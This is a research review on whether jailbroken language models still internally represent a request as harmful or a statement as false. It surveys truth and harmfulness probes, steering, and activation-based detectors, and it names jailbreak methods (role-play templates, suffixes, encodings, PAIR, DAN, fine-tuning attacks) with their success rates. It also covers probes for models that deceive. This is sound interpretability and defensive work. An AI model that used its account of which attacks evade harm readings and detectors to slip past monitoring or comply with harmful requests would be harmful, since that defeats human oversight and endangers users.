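# Do jailbroken language models internally register that what they say is false?

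## Jailbreaks, probes and what counts as a model knowing better

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The model may then write instructions for making a poison, or a news article full of invented statistics, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers with access to the model's internals can examine the numbers it computes while producing such an answer and check whether they still indicate that the request is harmful or the statement is false. If they do, a monitor could use them to detect the problem even where the text looks innocent.

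A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. It learns to refuse requests later, when its developers train it on conversations by giving it good replies to imitate and rewarding replies that human raters or another model rate highly. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, a refusal gets the higher rating. This training changes how likely the model is to answer but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about chemistry, so a jailbreak can still extract that information. Attackers disguise a request by translating, encoding or rephrasing it, or they put it in a story and assign the model a character. They also append strings of characters that a search algorithm found to work, persist over many turns, or write the first words of a compliant reply themselves and leave the model to continue (a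 prefill).

### Harmful output and false output

Jailbroken outputs can differ in whether they are false and whether they deceive the user. A correct synthesis route for a poison is harmful but true, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A fabricated article about a vaccine is false, but it does not deceive a user who asked for a fabrication. A model may also give the user a recipe that cannot work and present it as genuine, which does mislead the user.

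Researchers disagree about whether the fabricated article is a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines lying as outputting a false statement despite "knowing" the truth in some demonstrable sense, and gives requested misinformation as an example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, treat following an instruction to answer wrongly as compliance, which is separate from whether the resulting sentence is true. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by using a narrower term, the "knowing falsehood", which is a statement the model makes while believing it false. Because only the belief counts, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, and a wrong recipe from a model that never learned the right one is an error. The term also excludes misleading truths, which are a gap for lie detectors. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits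 of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are not false.

A statement can also be false but harmless, such as "Lyon is the capital of France." In a jailbreak, harm is first of all a property of the request, so researchers can look for it before the model starts to reply. They can look for falsehood only once there is a statement to examine. Refusal is distinct from registering harm, since a model could register the harm and comply anyway. Researchers therefore look for separate directions in the space of a model's internal vectors. True and false statements separate along a truth direction, and harmful and harmless requests along a harmfulness direction. A refusal direction makes the model refuse when researchers add it and comply when they remove it.

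### From activations to a probe

A model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, and adds the result to the vector. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the vector for the first word of "The earth is round" therefore cannot encode a judgment of whether the sentence is true. The vector for the last word can, which is why most truth probes read the end of a statement.

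Marks and Tegmark checked by experiment which token positions matter. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the false sentence that Chicago is in Canada and had it label the sentence TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards TRUE. The swaps that had an effect were over the city's name, over the sentence's last word and the full stop after it, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was already selecting its answer. The choice of layer also matters. Azaria and Mitchell got their best readings from the 20th layer of one model and the 16th of the other.

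A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors while leaving the model itself untouched. They run the model on $N$ labelled statements, record the vector $h_i$ over the last token of each statement at a chosen layer, and set $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and $y_i = 0$ for a false one. Logistic regression turns a vector into a probability,

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

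and looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log\left(1 - p(h_i)\right) \right].$$

The sum grows whenever the probe gives a true statement a low probability or a false statement a high one. The weight vector $w$ is then a candidate truth direction. A cruder method needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average vector of the true statements and subtracts the average vector of the false ones:

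$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

With the data centred on zero, a new statement counts as true if $\theta \cdot h$ is positive.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark explain why, and their argument can be illustrated with an invented example in which vectors have only two entries. Truth moves a vector by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the sentence's formality, moves it by anything from −3 to 3 along (1, 1). Formality averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. But this direction classifies statements poorly, since a false statement with formality 2 lands at (1, 2), on the "true" side. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which ignores formality and classifies every statement correctly. However, (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding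 it to an activation makes the sentence both more "true" and less formal.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark used steering to compare difference of means with logistic regression. They shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. In LLaMA-2-13B, using directions from statements about cities and their negations, difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. In the 70B model, the gap shrank to 0.81 against 0.61, and logistic regression scored slightly higher when they shifted the activations of true statements to make the model label them FALSE.

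Many experiments report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing averages 0.5. A probe that always ranks false statements above true ones gets 0, and reversing the sign of its scores would raise its AUROC to 1.

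A probe can misclassify many statements and still have a high AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks them. If a change of context added 0.5 to all six scores, the ranking would stay the same, but a cut-off at 0.5 would label every statement true. Azaria and Mitchell found a milder case when they tested probes on 245 sentences that one of the models had written itself (on-policy text). A probe on the 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but labelled only 64 percent of the sentences correctly with the cut-off at 0.5. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71 percent.

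### The search for a truth direction

Keeping track of truth can help a model predict the next token. Azaria and Mitchell observe that a text is more likely to correct a misconception after claiming that the sun orbits the Earth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model whose training data grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error.

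The search began without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes–no questions and answered each one both ways, which gives a pair of statements $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$, one of them true. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would give nothing away, and looked for a probe $p$ that minimises, on average over the pairs,

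$$\left[\, p(x^{+}) - \left(1 - p(x^{-})\right) \right]^2 + \min\left\{ p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-}) \right\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalizes it for answering 0.5 to everything. This method, contrast-consistent search, reached 71.2 percent accuracy on average, against 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers. In another test, a series of wrongly answered questions came before the prompt to mislead the model. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8. This is an early example of a model whose answers get worse while a probe of its internal states stays accurate. It rests on one model, because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others.

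Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71 percent on one model and 83 percent on the other. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared probes with outputs on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Steering Alpaca, a related model, along the directions they found raised its share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

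Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger LLaMA model. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than chance. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 60 percent at best.

Marks and Tegmark had more success when they trained probes on statements together with their negations. They also used negated statements to test whether probes merely detect how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the likely next word is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

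Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions in place of one. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $q$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Up to noise, and with $\mu$ as the average for the topic, the activation is

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau q\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ one that flips with negation. Affirmative statements then separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, and its reading of a negated statement is $\tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$. If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the probe gets negated statements backwards, which would account for accuracies below one half. Training on both kinds isolates $t_G$.

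Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes beat chance in none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, in four for Llama-3.1-8B and in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A truth probe's failure on a small model from 2023 may therefore reveal little about a stronger one. More recently, *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's estimator once, to Qwen3-32B, and the resulting direction ranked held-out statements with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 inside 15 variants of that model. With the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, however, it typically caught only half of its targets.

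### Grounds for saying that a model believes something

None of this establishes that the model *believes* what the probe reads, and a knowing falsehood requires a belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues propose three working criteria for belief, any of which is enough. The first is evidence in the context. If a tool has just returned a failed test result, the model counts as believing that the test failed. The second is the model's answer in a neutral setting. If the model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive, and reliably gives the opposite answer when the prompt is changed just enough to remove it, the neutral answer counts as its belief. The third is training. A model counts as believing a fact if it could only have done well on its training data by absorbing that fact. This covers common knowledge.

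A model's default belief is what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant when nothing rewards a false answer. This definition works well for questions about vaccines or capital cities. It is hard to apply to requests for poison recipes, because the ordinary assistant refuses them, leaving no neutral answer to compare with the jailbroken one. Models that researchers have trained to lie pose a similar problem, and *Did You Lie?* reports that most of them do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

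The criteria can also conflict. When a jailbreak fills the context with apparent evidence for a claim that the model's training contradicts, the first criterion supports one belief and the third supports the opposite belief. Experiments on long conversations and role-play provide direct evidence about which of the two the activations follow.

### What a probe may be reading instead

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raise an objection to probes that better data would not resolve. Researchers need to train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. More data would rule out some of these alternatives but not all,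 because distinguishing the rest from truth would require statements whose labels are disputed.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinion, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Likewise, a probe's output may be accurate and depend entirely on a model's activations without being something the model believes or uses. From Harding's work they take three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) develops a list of four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models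 have beliefs. Tracking the truth could well help a system predict text, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does so.

Contrast-consistent search is more exposed to the objection than methods that use labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes–no feature can satisfy the method's two conditions. Let $f$ be such a feature, equal to 0 or 1 for each question, and set $p(x^{+}) = f$ and $p(x^{-}) = 1 - f$. The probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero even if $f$ only records whether a question has an even number of letters. They then showed that the problem arises in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance,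 and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the film, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Jailbreaks often supply a character with opinions, so they could cause the same failure.

Training a probe on labelled statements narrows down which feature it finds but does not fully determine it. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone. It scored 82 percent there and averaged 54 percent across eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets brought accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70 percent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that some probes fail to separate truth from the answer an instruction prescribes, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns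 that probes may track coherence or likelihood. Still, probes do not find such a direction in every network. Bao and colleagues trained the same probes on a Llama model with random weights and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model.

Even a probe that does read truth shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it, as Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) stress in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They studied cases where a probe disagreed with the model's own answer in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small older models. In most of these cases the probe or the model was unsure, so the disagreement did not show the model knowing one thing and asserting another. The probe did better because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Confident disagreement, with the probe right and the model wrong, was common on only one of three datasets.

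Steering gives stronger evidence that a model uses a direction, because pushing on the direction can change the output only if the two are connected somehow. But it is not conclusive either. Marks and Tegmark also steered with the direction that separates likely from unlikely text, which is generally a poor guide to truth, and in the 13B model it scored 0.70 at making false statements pass as true. This may be because truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated in the sentences they tested. The best case for a truth direction would therefore show that it classifies statements unlike those it came from, including some where truth and likelihood diverge, and that steering with it changes what the model does.

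### Suppressed, changed or never registered

Three hypotheses could explain why a model complies with a jailbreak, and they predict different readings from a frozen probe. Researchers fit this kind of probe on ordinary text and then apply it unchanged to the jailbroken conversation.

| Hypothesis | Frozen probe during the jailbreak | The same content in a neutral setting |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed knowledge: the representation stays intact and only the output changes | Still marks the request as harmful or the statement as false, with an AUROC about as high as before | The probe marks it, and the model can identify the harm or correct the falsehood |
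| Changed representation: the context alters what the model marks as true or harmful | AUROC falls towards 0.5, or below it if the marks flip | The probe marks it, and the model can identify the harm or correct the falsehood |
| Non-recognition: the model never registers the harm or falsehood | No mark at any token or layer | No mark, and the model cannot identify the harm or correct the falsehood |

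Burns and colleagues lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without affecting the probe, which fits suppressed knowledge. A result in *Not One Belief* (2026) looks more like a changed representation. The researchers froze a probe after the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, and after the user's next turn its output followed whichever answer the model kept. Non-recognition is the obvious candidate when a request is in a cipher that the model reads poorly. The neutral test must then use the enciphered text, since a plain version would only show that the model recognises the plain version.

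If the frozen probe's AUROC falls, the result is harder to interpret than if it holds up. The information may have moved to a different direction, where a new probe fitted inside the jailbroken context could still find it. But that new probe might have learned some regularity of the task rather than anything about truth, a risk that *Not One Belief* raises for probes generally. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cautions that an AUROC below chance does not by itself show that the model has lost track of the truth.

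The same hypothesis need not hold throughout a conversation. A model might represent a request as harmful at the end of the request but stop doing so a few tokens into its reply. Or it might keep representing harm accurately while its representation of what is true shifts with the story it is telling.

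## Do rewritten and disguised requests still register as harmful?

Attackers can give the model an argument for complying with a request, such as an appeal to authority (persuasion); wrap the request in a longer text that sets rules or a role for the model (a template); or append a machine-generated string of characters (an adversarial suffix). The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so researchers can compare its activations for the altered and plain requests. These experiments concern only harm, not falsehood.

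Studies of rewritten and disguised requests have conflicting results. In some, the model still represents the disguised request as harmful but no longer refuses it, which fits suppressed knowledge. In others, the model represents the request as less harmful, or as harmless, which looks more like a changed representation.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that chat models represent harm and refusal along different directions. In a chat model's prompt, a few fixed tokens after the user's last word mark the end of the user's turn. Without these closing tokens, models refused markedly fewer harmful requests. Processing at the closing tokens therefore seems to affect refusal, even though the model has already processed the whole request by then. To investigate, the researchers compared activations at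 the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the entire prompt. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

Harm and refusal usually coincide, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. To pull them apart, Zhao and colleagues collected plain requests on which the models had erred: harmful ones they accepted and harmless ones they refused. The correctly handled requests formed two reference clusters, and the test was which cluster each error fell closer to. With $\mu_H$ as the average activation of the refused harmful requests and $\mu_S$ as that of the accepted harmless ones, one version of the score is

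$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_S).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a positive score means the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. If a token encodes harm, accepted harmful requests should score high there and refused harmless ones low. If it encodes refusal, the reverse should be true.

At the last instruction token, requests that the model handled wrongly clustered by whether they were harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept was still grouped with other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model accepted or refused them, and the same request was grouped with the harmless ones. The researchers also tested the other closing tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only one where both accepted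 harmful requests and refused harmless requests clustered by harm in every model.

Zhao and colleagues point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the clusters at the end of the prompt have another possible explanation. The model may misclassify some requests by that point. An accepted harmful request would then cluster with the harmless ones because the model had classified it as harmless, and the position would encode harmfulness after all, though sometimes incorrectly. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering.

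Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the two cluster centres at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. They report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, so the directions are close to perpendicular. But adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so counting refusals can't distinguish them.

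The reply inversion task gets around this by reversing the usual link between harm and refusal, so that the model uses a word of agreement to identify a harmful request. The prompt contains a request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request is to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When the request is to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes that answer to "No".

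The last of these results weakens the evidence from the cake example. The researchers explain it by saying that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal whatever the question, which is more plausible than that it made the model judge bombs harmless. But if so, the direction would have pushed the model towards "No" in the cake example anyway, so the unchanged "No" is weak evidence that its judgment of harm stayed the same. The harmfulness direction provides stronger evidence. It makes the model refuse in ordinary conversation but say "Certainly" here, which a direction that merely promoted refusal would not do.

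A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a related objection on the forum LessWrong, that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The research team agreed that the direction may control the output of refusal words rather than true refusal. They also predicted that results would be mixed if the prompt stopped prescribing the two answers, and that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline outright.

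### What survives persuasion, suffixes and retraining

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or templates. Refusal scores were negative overall, so at the end of the prompt the jailbreaks resembled accepted requests. Harmfulness scores remained high for some of them. The result therefore supports suppressed knowledge only for certain attacks, a limit the paper's abstract also states.

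The clearest figures come from Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues that labels a request harmful or harmless according to the cluster its activation falls into. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. So Qwen2's activations still indicated harm for three quarters of these prompts, even though the model complied with them. Across the other types of jailbreak, Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. It was also good at recognising harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it did not get its results by calling everything harmful.

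An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need to disguise harmful requests. A fine-tuning attack trains the model on examples of compliance until it accepts them, and removing the refusal direction from its activations has a similar effect on behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks barely changed the harmfulness reading, and that Latent Guard still worked on the retrained models. This is stronger evidence for suppressed knowledge than the jailbreak results, because the wording of the request stays the same, so it can't explain changes in the activations.

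They suggest that such attacks spread so easily from one kind of harm to another because training a model to accept one kind of harmful request may weaken a refusal mechanism that all risk categories share. This remains a conjecture, based on the similarity of refusal directions across categories. Harmfulness directions differ more between categories, so a single one may detect some kinds of harm better than others.

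### A signal of harm beside a signal to comply

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) propose in *JBShield* that a model can register harm and still comply because jailbreaks add a "jailbreak concept" that overrides the "toxic concept" without erasing it. They tested nine attacks on five models (Mistral-7B, two Vicuna models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), using 32,600 jailbreak prompts in total.

To find the toxic concept, they paired harmful prompts with benign ones at random and subtracted the activations at the last token, which gives a difference $d_i$ for each pair. A singular value decomposition then finds the unit vector that captures as much of these differences as possible,

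$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2.$$

They repeated this with jailbreak prompts in place of the plain harmful ones, to see whether a similar concept would appear. Pairs of jailbreak and plain harmful prompts gave them the jailbreak concept. To interpret each vector, they multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words and listed the words with the highest scores. In layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the toxic concept came out as follows:

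| Prompts | Words with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical |
| Optimised suffixes (the attack GCG) | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn |
| Role-play templates (AutoDAN) | character, persona, caution, disclaimer |
| Base64 encoding | decode, base, received, unfortunately |
| Templates that users shared online | understood, received, hell |
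| Indirect hints (Puzzler) | bekan, implement, pdata, erste |

The words for the jailbreak concept were often "sure" or "yes", or terms describing the disguise, such as "persona" and "translate". Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts much as they do in plain ones. The match is strong for optimised suffixes, but the words listed for hints and internet templates include no warnings. This may be because the method compares a jailbreak with an ordinary request, which differs from it in many ways besides harm.

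The JBShield detector flags a prompt if it activates both the toxic and jailbreak concepts. It subtracts the average activation for benign prompts from the new prompt's activation and checks whether the difference points along the toxic vector. It then subtracts the average for harmful prompts instead and checks the result against the jailbreak vector. After calibration on 30 benign prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 prompts from the attack being tested, its accuracy averaged 0.95 across models and attacks, compared with 0.62 for Llama Guard.

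The negative examples in that test were plain benign prompts, so a detector could do well by recognising the template rather than the harm inside it. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play prompts from AutoDAN and replaced the harmful request in each with a benign one. If the toxic concept tracks harm, it should now be absent. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B registered it in only 23, 57 and 79 of the prompts, but Mistral-7B registered it in 692 and Vicuna-13B in 686. A "toxic concept" detected in a role-play jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that either of these last two models noticed the harm, and the word list above comes from one of them.

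When JBShield strengthened the toxic vector and weakened the jailbreak vector, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 2 percent. With either intervention alone, the rate was 12 or 13 percent. Both vectors therefore affect compliance, but this doesn't show whether the jailbreaks had overridden the signal of harm or weakened it, since strengthening that signal could stop them in either case.

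### Jailbreaks that lower the harmfulness reading

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied a larger range of attacks and reached a different conclusion. They used 352 harmful requests, 26 types of jailbreak and seven models, concentrating on four that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with the same structure and most of the same words, then averaged the differences between the paired activations at the last token of the instruction. These close pairs control for topic and phrasing better than random pairs do.

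With a plain harmful request, the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. With a successful jailbreak, the similarity ended lower than with a plain request. This held for every type of jailbreak plotted in Vicuna 13B, and other models showed similar patterns. The difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

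The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness reading most were not the most successful. These two types hide the request among harmless writing tasks, and in Vicuna 13B they succeeded in 79 and 33 percent of attempts, while a template that assigns the model an amoral character succeeded in 97 percent. In Qwen1.5, a similar character template worked about 96 percent of the time despite having a relatively small effect on the reading. Ball and colleagues measured the reading only for successful attempts, and failed ones may lower it just as much.

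They tested the role of harmfulness more directly by steering. For each type of jailbreak they computed a vector $v$, the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a request. Subtracting one type's vector stopped nearly all jailbreaks of the other types too. They then removed the component along the harmfulness direction $u$,

$$r = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\, u,$$

and repeated the experiment with what was left. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still succeeded after each intervention.

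| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |

In three of the four models, much of the vector's ability to stop jailbreaks came from its harmfulness component, but in MPT 7B almost none did. Even in the other three, the rest of the vector worked better than a random one, so jailbreaks have something in common besides their effect on harmfulness. This experiment has the same limitation as the one with JBShield. Subtracting the full vector could block a jailbreak that had never lowered the harmfulness reading, because the subtraction adds harmfulness to the activations, and Ball and colleagues found that adding harmfulness makes models refuse even harmless questions.

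In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell safe prompts from harmful ones at each layer of five models, then applied them to prompts from seven jailbreak methods. They used linear, cluster-based and PCA-based probes so that the results would not depend on one probe design. They counted a jailbreak as deceiving the model if the probe labelled the prompt's activation safe. Across models and methods, jailbreaks shifted activations towards the safe region.

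They also looked for the parts of the network behind this shift. For a component with output $F(x)$, they computed a refusal score

$$rs = F(x) \cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - F(x) \cdot u_{\text{affirm}},$$

where the two vectors $u$ represent a typical word of refusal and a typical word of agreement. Jailbreaks amplified the components that favour agreement and suppressed those that favour refusal, and the size of this change correlated strongly with the shift towards the safe region.

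He et al. interpret the shift as a distortion of the model's perception of harm. But the probe's direction may be closer to what Zhao et al. call refusal, because when He et al. translated it into vocabulary to choose their refusal and agreement words, one end gave "Sorry" and the other gave "Sure". The training data could not distinguish harmfulness from refusal, since models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones. If the probes did measure refusal, a model that recognised the harm but suppressed that knowledge would also shift towards "safe".

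### Why the readings disagree

Token position alone does not explain the conflict. According to Zhao and colleagues, models encode harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token of the prompt. Jailbreaks that suppress only refusal should therefore look harmful at the end of the instruction and harmless at the end of the prompt. But Ball and colleagues found less harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found the toxic concept still active at the last token of the input.

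Position may also matter because the last token of a template's instruction is often not the last token of the harmful request. The two jailbreaks that lowered the reading most in Ball and colleagues' experiments both end with a harmless task. The activations at the end may mostly reflect that task, even if earlier activations marked the request as harmful. Reading the activations at the end of the embedded request would test this. However, some character templates put the request last, and they also lowered the reading.

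Part of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure harmfulness. Cosine similarity depends on everything in an activation, including content unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmfulness direction is (1, 0) and a plain request produces the activation (3, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. If a template adds 4 units of something unrelated, the activation becomes (3, 4) and the similarity drops to 0.6, although the harmful component is still 3. Zhao and colleagues' score is the difference between two cosine similarities, so unrelated content like this can shrink it but can't change its sign. A request could therefore score lower on Ball and colleagues' measure and still fall in the harmful cluster on Zhao and colleagues'.

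The results also depend on how researchers extract and validate the direction. Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions and observing refusals, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the refusal direction passes the same check. Because the end of an instruction might encode the decision to refuse, Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drop became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, which suggests that the original direction did contain some refusal, but not enough to explain the whole effect. Only Zhao and colleagues used a test like reply inversion, in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers.

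*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a set of exploratory experiments on a family of open models, compared harmfulness directions from different stages of training. It reports that directions from any stage after pretraining steered the finished chat model much more effectively than directions from late in pretraining, which had only a modest effect. A harmfulness direction taken from a chat model may therefore get part of its influence on behaviour from the training that also taught the model to refuse.

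Different attacks change a model's internal harmfulness and refusal signals in different ways, even when these are measured the same way. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks along one harmfulness direction and one refusal direction while the model is still processing the prompt. DAN, a template that tells the model to act as an unrestricted assistant, lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, pushed harmfulness below zero and raised refusal. CodeAttack, which puts the request into a programming task, suppressed both, and its prompts clustered closely with benign ones.

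The DAN result therefore fits suppressed knowledge, and the PAIR result looks like a changed representation. Unrelated content can't explain the PAIR result, because it would not turn a positive reading negative. The PAIR result is also hard to reconcile with any simple account of refusal, since the model complied even though its activations moved towards refusing. CodeAttack could be a case of changed representation or of non-recognition. Deciding between them would require asking the model in a neutral setting whether the coded request is harmful.

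These results may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found warning words for PAIR in Mistral-7B, even though *HARC* reports a negative harmfulness reading for the same attack. Zhang and colleagues read the last token of the input, where refusal is strongest according to Zhao and colleagues, and PAIR raises refusal. Their "toxic concept" may therefore have been partly a refusal signal. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and prompts. The *HARC* comparison is still the best evidence that disguised requests do not all register in the same way, because it measures different attacks along the same directions.

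### Features that predict whether a jailbreak will work

A harmfulness reading does not show whether the model will comply. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods, ran them on five models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The probes used only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Some were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect non-linear features. A feature is non-linear if, for example, moderate values make a jailbreak succeed but very low and very high values make it fail, so no single cut-off separates successes from failures.

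Probes that combined all layers predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with more than 80 percent accuracy in three models and at least 70 percent in Gemma and Qwen. When Kirch and colleagues left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy averaged below 70 percent in most cases and often fell below chance, because the probes had learned what makes particular attacks work. Ball and colleagues could stop one type of jailbreak with a vector from another. The two results may be compatible, since an intervention that restores refusal may stop several attacks even if each suppressed refusal in a different way.

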